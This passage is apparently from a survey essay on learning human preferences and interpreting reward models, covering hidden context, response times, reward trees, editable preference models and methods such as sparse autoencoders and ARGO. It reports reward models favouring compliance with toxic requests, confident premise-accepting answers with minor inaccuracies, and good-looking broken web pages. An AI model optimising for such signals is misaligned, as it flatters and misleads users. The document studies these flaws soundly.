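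The lift may still be the better choice, but the comparisons can't show whether it is. Suppose the three better-off judges value the train at 10 and the lift at 2, while the other two value them at 0 and 3. The train has the higher average utility, 6 against 2.4. If the train's values stay the same but the better-off judges value the lift at 9 and the other two value it at 10, the lift has the higher average, 9.4 against 6. The judges would give the same answers in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, no method can always rank options by their average utility, even with unlimited comparisons. The standard fit does get that ranking right if the noise from the hidden context is independent across options and has the same spread for each.

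In one hypothetical example, most users of a chatbot for college applicants come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often, which helps most users a little and harms the others a lot.

As a partial remedy, the researchers fit a range of utilities to each response instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which people had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. In one version of the model, hidden context accounted for 11% of the variation in utility in the helpfulness half, 23% in the harmlessness half, and 47% when the researchers combined the halves without marking which was which. The method can detect hidden context, but a person still has to work out what it is. A wide range of utilities can also serve as a warning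 about a response. A standard model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Penalising responses with a wide range cut this to 13% in the best case, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

### Preferences and mistakes explain the same behaviour

More complete records would show when Ines is short of money, but they wouldn't show which of her choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observed behaviour can show this. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour the two produce together.

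If Ines always takes the train over the bus, at least three pairs explain it:

- She wants the train, and she picks what she wants.
- She wants the bus, and she always picks what she wants least.
- She doesn't care either way, and picks the train out of habit.

Observers can extend each of the three explanations to cover everything she ever does. Better questions can often resolve the ambiguities in the previous section, but they can't help here because all three explanations predict the same answer to every question.

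The obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Any pair that explains the behaviour can also generate it, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
2. A few extra lines turn a program for the behaviour into the explanation that Ines has only habits. That explanation is therefore about as short as any can be.
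3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. The explanation in which she wants the opposite is therefore about as short as the original.

The steps assume a programming language in which such operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. The paper also argues, but does not prove, that a sensible account of a person's wants and mistakes is longer than the habits-only explanation. Such an account would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also reflect judgments about rationality, on which people differ. In an experiment on Allais's lotteries, people disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

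Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake that it can't learn from observation. Their argument shows convincingly that a system needs some of these assumptions, but not that it needs many. The Bradley–Terry model already assumes that people usually pick what they prefer, which is enough to rule out the idea that Ines secretly wants the bus. It is much harder to find an assumption that settles whether someone who takes the guaranteed $2,400 in Allais's lotteries is making a mistake.

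### Assumptions that might be enough

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless, since people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that anyone who knew both a person's behaviour and their irrationality could deduce that person's preferences. Nobody has a perfect model of human irrationality, so it matters how much an imperfect one would distort the result. Hong and Bhatia (2022) report in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small, carefully constructed biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so better psychology should steadily improve the estimates.

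That guarantee is useful only when the model is already nearly right. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which a system assumed random errors when the simulated person was irrational in some other way. In one example, the person could see only a few steps ahead and chose a nearby reward without noticing one further away. The system concluded that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the distant one, or more. Using the wrong model of error did far more damage than the irrationality itself. A system that knew how the person was irrational sometimes learned more than it would have from a rational person.

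Another approach is to collect more than one kind of evidence, such as how long people take to answer. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites research in psychology and neuroscience that links response times to the strength of preferences. In a common model, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the difference in utility, plus random noise, and the person answers when the total reaches ½ or −½. The choices then follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and

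u_A − u_B = average answer / average response time,

where choosing A counts as ½ and choosing B as −½. Suppose Ines picks the train over the bus ten times out of ten and the lift over the bus ten times out of ten. Her choices don't show which preference is stronger. If she takes twice as long over the lift, the formula makes the train's lead twice as large. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) builds an estimation method on this ratio, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that response times let a model adapt to new people in cases where choices alone can't.

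Response times wouldn't show that correcting dangerous medical advice matters more than correcting a spelling mistake, though, because people would quickly choose to do either. Response times are also behaviour, so interpreting them requires another assumption about how people decide.

A system can also compare what people do with what they approve of. Ines may book late every month and say afterwards that she should have booked early. This suggests booking late is a mistake, but only if the system trusts her opinion more than her bookings.

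Researchers can also build what they already know about people into their models. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that jointly infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. If a bias repeatedly stops someone from choosing an option they like, a model that allows only for noise may infer that they dislike it, whereas this one can consider both explanations. The model could predict which explanations human judges would find plausible in the same simple scenarios. This shows that its assumptions about people match those people make about each other, which may be as much as anyone can ask for if Armstrong and Mindermann are right. Other researchers model the simple rules people use to decide.

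Horter and colleagues get this knowledge from a language model. It estimates the probability D that a bias explains a person's chosen answer, and the fit then uses

β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − D)),

where θ sets how much suspicion is tolerable and k how sharply the weight falls beyond it. A clearly biased answer gets a β near 0 and has almost no effect on the scores, while a trustworthy one gets a β near 1. They tested this on questions with known answers, and simulated people who gave the biased answer three times out of four. The resulting models chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained in the usual way. But the test relied on an answer key, and the researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to correct the language model's judgments. That is reasonable for the Linda problem, where logic supplies the answer. Questions about what someone values rarely have such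 a key.

### Choices and incentives in language models

Language models show a similar gap between what they choose and what they do. Researchers can ask a model to choose between pairs of outcomes and fit utilities to its answers, as Mazeika and colleagues did in 2025. Zhou and Ackerman repeated this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), and the utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. A panel of other language models judged the work for a high-utility outcome better than the work for a low-utility one only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since urging them to make an effort improved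 quality in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The fitted utilities therefore described the models' choices accurately but did not act as incentives. They may still matter for other behaviour, since earlier work by Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman mention, found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused.

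## Can a preference model be built so that people can read it?

Ines can see that the formula for her five journeys values an hour of her time at about €52, and she can object if that is wrong. The formula is an interpretable preference model, one whose predictions are based on features, rules or sentences that a person can check. A neural network might predict the same choices equally well without containing any number she could object to. It would be a black-box model, meaning that people can see its predictions but not the grounds for them.

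Researchers hope that readable models will have four benefits. A reader may notice that a model gives the right answers for the wrong reasons before another system acts on it. The person whose preferences it describes can correct it directly, without answering hundreds more comparisons. The model may also need fewer answers to begin with, and it may predict new kinds of choices better. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives an example relevant to all four. When a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, people assume the reason is something like small classes, not Brown's place in the alphabet. A standard Bradley–Terry model given both facts treats them as equally plausible reasons. A model that considered only sensible reasons would have less to learn, and it might predict later choices better, since class size would probably still matter to the student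 when choosing a graduate school.

Limiting a preference model to sensible reasons lets it learn from fewer answers and predict new choices better, and it could have both advantages even if nobody read it. Catching and correcting its mistakes does depend on people, who may overlook an error or replace a good rule with a bad one. A readable model can also be wrong in a way that looks reasonable. For example, when two features nearly always rise and fall together, the model may attribute people's choices to the wrong one.

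### Behaviour, mechanism and labels

Suppose a programmer wants to understand a robot. With only a sealed copy of its software, she can run it in any situation and learn its behaviour. With the source code, she can follow each step and learn its mechanism, even if someone has replaced every name in the code with random letters. She needs the proper names to learn the labelled mechanism, which also includes which part stores the robot's beliefs, which holds its preferences and which picks its actions.

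Many mechanisms produce the same behaviour, and many sets of labels fit the same mechanism. Preferring the simplest explanation works well for choosing between mechanisms but badly for choosing labels. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that one of the simplest ways to label any agent is to say that it has no preferences and acts purely from habit.

Developers can inspect every weight in a neural reward model, so they know its whole mechanism, but they don't know what its parts represent. To make a preference model readable, they have to build it from named parts and make sure the names are accurate. A part called "honesty" that actually responded to formal wording would mislead people more than an unnamed part.

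A sceptic could object that nothing inside an agent has to correspond to "preferences". Ines's brain may contain hunger, habits and the memory of a bad night on a bus, and "she prefers trains" may be a conclusion that onlookers draw from these. One reply is that such conclusions are useful. Someone who knows that each hockey team wants to score in the other's goal can easily predict what will change when the teams switch ends. But people have a lot of practice at working out what others think and want, and a division that comes naturally to them may not come naturally to a machine.

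Designers can avoid this problem in a preference model because they choose its parts. But the model may still be wrong about how Ines chooses, since a readable rule can predict her choices without being the rule she uses.

### A tree of rules for flying

Expert pilots recognise good flying when they see it but can't always explain what makes it good. That suits comparisons, but engineers in aviation also need to check what a system has learned. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replaced the usual neural network with a reward tree. This is a series of yes-or-no questions about a moment in a flight, such as whether the altitude is below 50. The answers lead to one of the tree's end points, called leaves, and each leaf has a reward. The method has four steps:

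1. Fit a Bradley–Terry score to each whole flight from the comparisons.
2. Divide each flight's score evenly over its moments. The reward of a leaf is the average over all the moments that fall into it.
3. Grow the tree by one question at a time, always adding the question that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted.
4. Remove questions that improve the predictions too little to justify a larger tree.

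The researchers then trained a simulated jet on the tree's rewards. After each new flight, a judge compared it with earlier ones, and the researchers regrew the tree from scratch. They stopped after 200 flights and 1,000 comparisons. The judge was a program that followed a hidden formula, not a pilot, so the researchers could measure how much worse the jet flew when trained on comparisons instead of on the formula itself. In the results below, 0 means the jet flew as well as one trained on the formula, 1 means it flew as badly as one making random moves, and a negative number means it flew better than the formula-trained jet. Each figure is the median of ten runs.

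| Task | Neural network | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Turn onto another jet's path and follow it | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase a jet that flies erratically | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Approach a runway | 0.014 | 0.050 |

The readable trees led to worse performance than the neural networks on every task, though not much worse on two of them. On the first and third tasks, the trees reproduced more of the judge's comparisons than the neural networks did but still led to worse flying, so a model that matches the comparisons better evidently doesn't always give more useful rewards.

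The best tree for the chase had 17 leaves, few enough to read by hand. The judge's formula penalised straying from an ideal distance of 20, losing sight of the other jet, rolling, and dropping below an altitude of 50. The tree had learned the altitude limit exactly but not the ideal distance, since the smallest distance in any of its rules was 43.3. It also used some features that were not in the formula, such as the jets' closing speed. One leaf wrongly rewarded being more than 73 from the other jet, and the researchers traced this error to a single moment in one of the best flights.

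They could also trace the altitude rule back to the evidence. The low reward for flying below 50 came from 30 moments in four flights. In 49 comparisons, the judge chose between one of those flights and a flight that had entered the neighbouring leaf but never dropped below 50, and preferred the second kind every time. An engineer who doubted the rule could look up those 49 answers, but would have no comparable way to check a neural network.

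This is good evidence that a reader can find wrong grounds in a reward tree, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers noticed that distance was missing because they had written the judge's formula. A pilot would have had to notice a missing rule, which is harder than spotting a bad one. The tree also used 30 named features that the researchers had chosen with engineers' help, and these included everything in the formula.

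### Rules like the ones people use

A tree can predict someone's choices without resembling how that person thinks, and this matters to some people. In an earlier study on allocating donated kidneys, one participant complained that AI systems "don't think like a human". In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) tried to build a model from the shortcuts people report using. For example, some people care whether a patient has any dependents but not how many.

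Their model works in two stages. First, a separate rule for each feature turns its value into a number of points. Then a fixed formula adds up the points and converts the difference between the two options into a probability:

P(A over B) = σ(Σ [hᵢ(Aᵢ) − hᵢ(Bᵢ)]),

where Aᵢ is the value of feature i for option A, hᵢ is the rule for that feature, and σ is an S-shaped curve. With the logistic curve, this is a Bradley–Terry model. Each rule can be drawn as a graph. If Ines really never paid more than €100, her graph for cost would drop sharply at €100, whereas a single weight per euro would hide the limit. One feature can also change the rules for the others, so that price might matter less to her when she is travelling for work.

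The researchers tested the model on choices between pairs of kidney patients. In one study, 15 people gave about 383 usable answers each, and in another, 40 people gave about 330 each. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person and tested it on 30% of that person's answers. They also tested the model on five simulated people who followed known rules.

| Average held-out accuracy | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
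|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for each feature | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| One weight per feature | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The rules predicted real people's choices no better than an ordinary weighted sum, so any advantage has to come from what people can learn by reading them. According to the fitted rules, participant P4, the paper's main example, cared most about dependents and drinking and largely ignored past crimes. Having one dependent instead of none mattered much more than having two instead of one, and the years of life a transplant would add mattered only for patients without dependents. A weighted sum fitted to the same answers showed which features mattered most, but neither of these subtler patterns. It was 76% accurate and the rules were 78% accurate, a gap well within the variation between test runs.

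Nobody asked P4 whether these were the real reasons, and Cousins and colleagues say that user studies are still needed to test how readable their models are. The simulated people provide firmer evidence because their rules were known. One gave patients one point for having dependents and one point for having waited more than six years, and the fitted graphs showed both steps. This shows that the method can recover such rules from someone who uses them, but not that P4 used them.

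The model also can't fully represent one of the shortcuts that inspired it. Some people count how many features favour each patient, which can lead to circular preferences like Ines's among ice-cream flavours. The version the researchers tested can't reproduce circular preferences because it gives each patient a single total.

### Asking which features mattered

Researchers can ask people for their reasons instead of inferring them from hundreds of choices. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, did this with pictures of mushrooms that differed in six features, including colour, shape and smell. People chose the better mushroom, compared the two feature by feature, and described in words which features had mattered.

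The method also learns from the features people don't mention. If someone mentions only colour, the method assumes that the other five features made no difference to the choice. A program can then swap any of those five between the two mushrooms and record the same preference. Each feature can be swapped or left alone, so one answer can become up to 2⁵, or 32, training examples.

In simulations, this approach produced accurate reward functions from fewer comparisons than the usual method needed, especially when only one of the six features mattered. It also helped in a flight-booking task, where a language model had to identify the relevant features from descriptions people wrote in their own words. Answers from 36 people in a mushroom study, split into three groups of 12, gave similar results.

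The researchers gave those 36 people formulas for how tasty each mushroom was and taught them to calculate the scores, so they knew exactly which features mattered. People asked about their own preferences may not know this, and in Wu's experiment people readily gave reasons for choices they had never made. People who compared features as well as mushrooms took longer and found the task harder than people who compared only mushrooms. But those who did both and also wrote descriptions reported no such difficulty, which suggests that groups of 12 were too small to settle how much effort comparing features adds.

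A feature that someone doesn't mention may also still matter to them. Suppose Ines takes the lift with her colleague over the train with two changes and explains that changing trains is a nuisance. She doesn't mention price, because the lift is cheaper anyway. The method would swap the prices and infer that she would still take the lift if it cost €45 and the train cost €15, though she might not.

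### Dimensions with names

Films and moral dilemmas don't come with a short list of features the way mushrooms, kidney patients and train journeys do. Developers usually represent a film or dilemma by an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Similar texts get similar numbers. Wojtowicz and colleagues used embeddings of 4,096 numbers. A model with a weight for each number could fit 20 choices in countless ways, and a reader couldn't interpret any of the weights.

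Their solution relies on the fact that language models are good at suggesting sensible reasons for a choice. It has five stages:

1. Sample 100 pairs of options, such as pairs of films, ranging from very similar to very different.
2. Have a language model write five reasons for choosing each option, which makes 1,000 reasons in all.
3. Have it group the reasons into themes and condense them into ten or fifteen dimensions, each with a name and a description of its low and high ends.
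4. Have it compare options on each dimension, for example by asking which of two films has more emotional depth, and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts so that every option gets a score.
5. For each dimension, find the weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers that best predicts those scores.

The last stage connects the name to the embedding, so that a computer can place a new film on every dimension without querying the language model again. The dimensions for films include action, humour, suspense and emotional depth. For example, *The Color Purple* is at the high end of emotional depth and *Meet the Spartans* is at the low end. The dimensions for moral dilemmas include moral integrity, privacy and respect for tradition.

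With ten dimensions, a person's preferences reduce to ten weights in a Bradley–Terry model. A negative weight means that the person dislikes that dimension.

The researchers tested this on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. About a third of the people in each study did nothing else. For each of them, the researchers repeatedly fitted the weights to 19 choices and predicted the remaining one. Predictions based on the named dimensions were correct more often than those based on ten random directions in the same embedding, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 points for films.

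Random directions are a weak baseline because ten of them capture on average only 10/4,096, or about 0.2%, of the variation between options, while the named dimensions capture about 15%. The result shows that a language model can find dimensions that matter to people, and that the benefit doesn't come merely from using fewer numbers. The paper describes the gain as an improvement over ordinary preference learning, but supporting that claim would require a comparison with an unrestricted model that uses all 4,096 numbers.

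A more informative comparison is with principal components, the ten unnamed directions along which the options vary most. The named dimensions predicted better than these components for dilemmas and about as well for films, so the readable model's predictions were no worse overall than those of an unreadable model of the same size.

None of these models predicts individual choices very well after only 20 answers. The researchers simulated people who cared about just two or three of the ten dimensions and chose with some randomness, and the fitted weights still predicted only 56–65% of their held-out choices.

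### Letting people edit the model

The remaining people in both studies could correct the model after each choice. They saw three statements about what the choice implied, such as "You aren't into action intensity". One group could keep or remove each statement. Another group could move each one to any of five levels, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

The researchers averaged these responses into a second estimate of the person's weights, θ̄, and then looked for the weights θ that minimised

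choice loss + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

The choice loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The middle term keeps the weights small, and the last term pulls them towards the person's own statements. A larger μ makes the model depend more on the statements and less on the choices.

At the end, people compared two summaries of their preferences, one from the edited model and one from a model that used the same dimensions but ignored their edits. The summaries used settings for λ and μ that were fixed in advance. The researchers later found that these settings gave the statements too much influence, so they also calculated accuracy with better settings chosen using other participants' data.

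| Domain and type of edit | Accuracy gain, better settings | Accuracy gain, settings people saw | Preference for edited summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 points | +1.8 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | +2.3 points | +1.1 points* | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 points* | +0.1 points* | +1.07 |
| Films, five levels | +2.6 points | +0.5 points* | +1.37 |

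*Not statistically distinguishable from zero. The last column uses a six-point scale on which positive numbers favour the edited summary.

Wojtowicz and colleagues draw attention to the third row, where people who kept or removed statements about films clearly preferred the edited summary, although their edits didn't improve accuracy at all. The problem extends beyond that row. All four groups preferred the edited version, but with the settings that produced the summaries people actually saw, the gain in accuracy was indistinguishable from zero in three of them.

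People may simply like a summary built from statements they have just approved. *Editable XAI* (2026) found something similar when people wrote and edited rules for predicting house prices. Most preferred rules that followed their own logic, even though the computer's rules predicted actual prices more accurately.

For personal preferences, it is less clear what counts as a mistake. The film study asked which film people would rather watch "right now", and someone who loves serious drama may have been in the mood for a comedy that afternoon. Her edits could therefore describe her lasting taste better than her 20 choices do. The experiment can't settle this because it measured accuracy only against those choices, but it shows that people's approval of a readable model is poor evidence that the model predicts what they will choose.

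After a handful of choices, the model with edits predicted much better than the one without, but by 20 choices they predicted almost equally well. This supports the idea that readable models need fewer comparisons. But people also had to check three statements for each comparison, which added 60 judgments over 20 choices, and the researchers didn't test whether more comparisons would have been a better use of that time.

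### Chatbot responses and new domains

For value learning, the most important benefit of a readable model would be better predictions in new kinds of situations, but these studies provide almost no evidence of it. Cousins and colleagues tested their rules on patients from the same range as the training data. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't test whether dimensions found in one domain work in another. Their method needs a new collection of options for each domain, and they recommend a pilot study with about 50 people to decide how much weight to give edits.

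They did apply the five stages to chatbot responses, but didn't test the result on people. The fifteen dimensions they found captured only 6% of the variation between responses. For dilemmas, films and wines, the figure was 15–17%. The dimensions for responses also overlapped more, as names like "conciseness" and "efficiency" suggest. Low coverage isn't necessarily a fault, because most differences between two texts don't affect which one a person prefers. But if a preference depends on something outside these dimensions, a model confined to them can't learn it, however many comparisons it receives. This is one reason other researchers train an unrestricted reward model first and look for readable features or rubrics afterwards.

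The list for chatbot responses includes clarity, depth, formality, creativity, sustainability and historical context, but not whether a response is true. This omission is serious because a model built on the list could favour a true answer over a false one only if the true answer was also better in some way on the list, such as being clearer or deeper.

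## Can a black-box reward model be read after training?

Developers can train an ordinary reward model and look for a readable description afterwards, instead of building the model from named parts. They can describe the choices the model learned from, the scores it gives, or the activity inside its network, but these descriptions don't always agree. For example, if people chose well-argued answers but the model learned to favour long ones, an accurate description of people's choices would be misleading about what the model favours.

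### Features in the difference between two responses

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe the choices mainly with a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns to represent its input as a set of features and then rebuild the input from them. "Sparse" means that only a few features can be active for any one input, which encourages each feature to stand for something specific.

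Here the input is the difference between two responses, A and B. A language model turns each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, and the autoencoder approximates the difference between the two embeddings as

e_A − e_B ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂.

Each d is a direction shared by every pair in the dataset, and the z in front of it measures how much the two responses differ in that direction. z is positive when A has more of the feature and negative when B does. On average, only four of the 32 z values are nonzero.

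The method has three steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on all the pairs in a dataset, ignoring which response people chose.
2. Show a language model five pairs with large values of a feature and have it write a short name, such as "uses emojis". Then have another language model judge 300 other pairs by that name, and keep the name only if the verdicts correlate with z.
3. Measure how well each feature predicts people's choices, using a logistic model that also includes the difference in length, since people often prefer longer responses.

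The first two steps need no human judgments, so developers can use them to check which features vary within the pairs, and therefore what the data could reveal, before paying anyone to judge the pairs. Participants received the same instructions for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, but the datasets turned out to measure different things. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses came from one model, which was asked for four responses with diverse values, and they differ more in content.

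The researchers applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems. The table gives examples from five of the datasets. The last column shows how much having the feature changes a response's predicted chance of winning, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Arena (public votes on chatbots) | Refuses the request | −31 |
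| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's early comparisons) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM (conversations about values) | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment (also about values) | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit (votes on comments) | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The other two datasets were PKU-SafeRLHF and Tulu 3.

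The most worrying finding was about refusals on Arena. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied. People overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. HH-RLHF's annotators had the opposite preference. Developers often combine the two datasets, so they may be training reward models on contradictory signals.

The sustainability result shows why a name needs checking against the examples. About 75% of Community Alignment's participants described themselves as in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. The rejected responses brought up sustainability unprompted, for example by recommending second-hand clothes to someone who wanted an elegant outfit for a formal event. People probably disliked the irrelevance, but a reward model could learn to penalise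 sustainability itself and then give a low score to a good answer to a question about recycling.

### How much a few features explain

Movva and colleagues compared predictions based only on the features with those of a reward model fine-tuned on the same choices. Across five datasets, the features had an average AUC of 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but this ranged from 93% on Arena to 30% on HH-RLHF.

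Some of the missing information never reached the autoencoder. A simple model that used all 1,536 numbers in the embeddings achieved only 77% of the reward model's improvement on average, and about half of it on HH-RLHF. The researchers think the embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct. The dimensions that Wojtowicz and colleagues found for chatbot responses did not include truth, and this method would probably have trouble finding it too.

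### Reversing the votes against refusals

To test whether the description was useful, Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a new reward model on the relabelled data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy on the other questions, on areas such as maths and following instructions, did not change significantly. The same relabelling would also change the scores of 16 of the 30 models in Arena's public chatbot ranking by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would gain 112 points and overtake Gemini 1.5 Pro.

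This is good evidence that the feature had picked out choices that were making the reward model unsafe, because changing those choices changed the model. But 46.2% is still poor. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that established reward models, all larger, scored between 82% and 98% on the same safety questions.

Relabelling also didn't make the reward model a more accurate record of what Arena's users wanted. They had preferred the responses that complied, and the researchers overrode their preferences in those pairs. That may well be the right decision for a public chatbot.

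### From choices to written principles

Features and their weights still take some interpreting. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, produce a list of sentences instead. In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. The researchers reverse this. They start with the judgments and look for a short constitution that would let a language model reproduce as many of them as possible:

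1. A language model looks at each comparison and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons, voting for one response or declaring the principle irrelevant.
5. The program discards principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of the comparisons, and keeps the best few, usually five.

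Testing a constitution is difficult because a language model already shares many human preferences. On ordinary human judgments, GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one. The researchers therefore reversed all the labels, so that the model had to learn preferences opposite to its own. With a constitution learned from 65 reversed comparisons, GPT-4o correctly predicted 66% of another 65, compared with 27% without one. With 324 comparisons for learning and 324 for testing, the figures were 61% and 34%.

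These gains are less impressive than they look, because reversing GPT-4o's usual choices would have been more accurate than using the constitution. If GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels, the opposite choices would have been right about 73% of the time, and about 66% of the time in the larger test. Findeis and colleagues also suggest that a few principles contrary to the model's own preferences might make it adopt an "opposite persona" and reverse its judgment even on comparisons the principles don't cover. In that case, the accuracy would partly reflect how the model reacts to the list, and would overstate how much of the data the list explains. The choice of judge model also matters, since GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles.

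The method is more convincing as a way to find biases. The researchers generated 400 candidate principles, picked out the suspicious ones and tested them on about 13,000 comparisons. A preference for "overly lengthy" responses applied to 97% of the Arena comparisons and correctly predicted 57% of those choices. In another dataset, AlpacaEval, a preference for numbered lists applied to only 12% of the pairs but correctly predicted 73% of those choices. Few people would mention either preference if asked what makes a good answer.

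Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, using each method's top ten features or principles for each dataset. Of their own 50 features, 43 were statistically significant predictors of people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. None of the principles captured the preference for unsafe answers on Arena. The principles tended to be broader, such as a preference for direct and specific answers, and some predicted choices that the features did not.

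### A rubric that imitates a reward model

A developer may also want to know what a particular reward model has learned, regardless of what the data contained. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGO, OpenAI's method for finding this out. ARGO searches for a rubric that makes a language-model judge agree with the reward model. For each pair of responses, both models give a probability that the first is better, and ARGO tries to minimise the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two.

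One language model writes many candidate rubrics. The judge applies each to a set of pairs, and reinforcement learning trains the writer to produce rubrics that lead to closer agreement. After each round, ARGO also rewrites the writer's instructions to include what worked and what didn't.

The researchers applied this to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users (population A) and the other on those of experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies (population B). Both rubrics include accuracy, but it ranks fourth for population A, after directness, concrete results and proactive help, and second for population B. The population A rubric describes concrete results, such as code or lists, as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also describes a preference for confident answers that accept the user's premise, and a penalty for refusing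 to guess. The population B rubric includes penalties for invented details and for claiming to have sent an email without sending one.

Sodhi and colleagues warn that a chatbot trained on population A's reward model could learn to give users exactly what they ask for, but with errors they would notice only on closer inspection. However, the two groups judged different prompts and responses, so differences in what people want don't fully explain the contrast between the rubrics.

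ARGO found a similar problem in a reward model for web pages. Its rubric gave the most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model preferred a page with broken buttons because it looked better.

The researchers also compared rubrics trained to imitate population A's reward model, which reached about 76% accuracy, with rubrics trained directly on the users' choices, which reached about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in people's choices, which gives the rubrics a cleaner training signal. That is plausible, but the 12-point gap doesn't show that the imitation rubrics describe users' preferences better. In the main results, accuracy means agreement with the reward model on held-out pairs, but the researchers don't specify which labels they used to calculate the 64%. If they used the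 reward model's labels, the rubrics trained to imitate it had an obvious advantage. If they used the users' own choices, noise in those choices would have lowered the score of even a perfect rubric.

For population B, the rubrics also changed during training. Early versions had detailed scoring rules, such as a cap on the total score for any response with an invented citation. Later versions dropped most of these rules and weights, and they agreed with the reward model more often. They are easier to read, but they leave the judge, which is itself a black box, to decide how to combine the criteria, including how much accuracy should count against fluency.

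### Reward models built on sparse features

Some researchers put a sparse autoencoder inside the reward model, so that its score depends on features that they can examine. Zhang and colleagues train one on the activity halfway through a language model, remove the later layers, and calculate the reward as a weighted sum:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M.

The version built on a language model with 8 billion parameters has about 65,000 features, of which up to 192 can be active for any response. GPT-4o names the features based on passages that activate them. This reward model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly higher than any other model in the comparison, including GPT-4.1 at 72.3. So in this case, the more readable design didn't reduce performance. When the researchers replaced the trained autoencoder with random weights before training the reward model, the score fell to 68.4.

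A reader can trace any score back to its features, but 192 features are a lot to read, and some of their names are doubtful. The examples for a feature named "ethical considerations" include a routine invitation to ask more questions, and those for "derogatory and offensive" include advice to live frugally and move house often to avoid attention.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects 256 features, half of them more common in preferred responses and half in rejected ones. It measures how strongly each feature is present in a response and feeds these measurements into a small neural network, which calculates the score. This needs less than 1% of the trainable parameters of an ordinary reward model. But only the inputs are readable, because the way the network combines them is hidden.

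### Predicting a model's choices and giving its grounds

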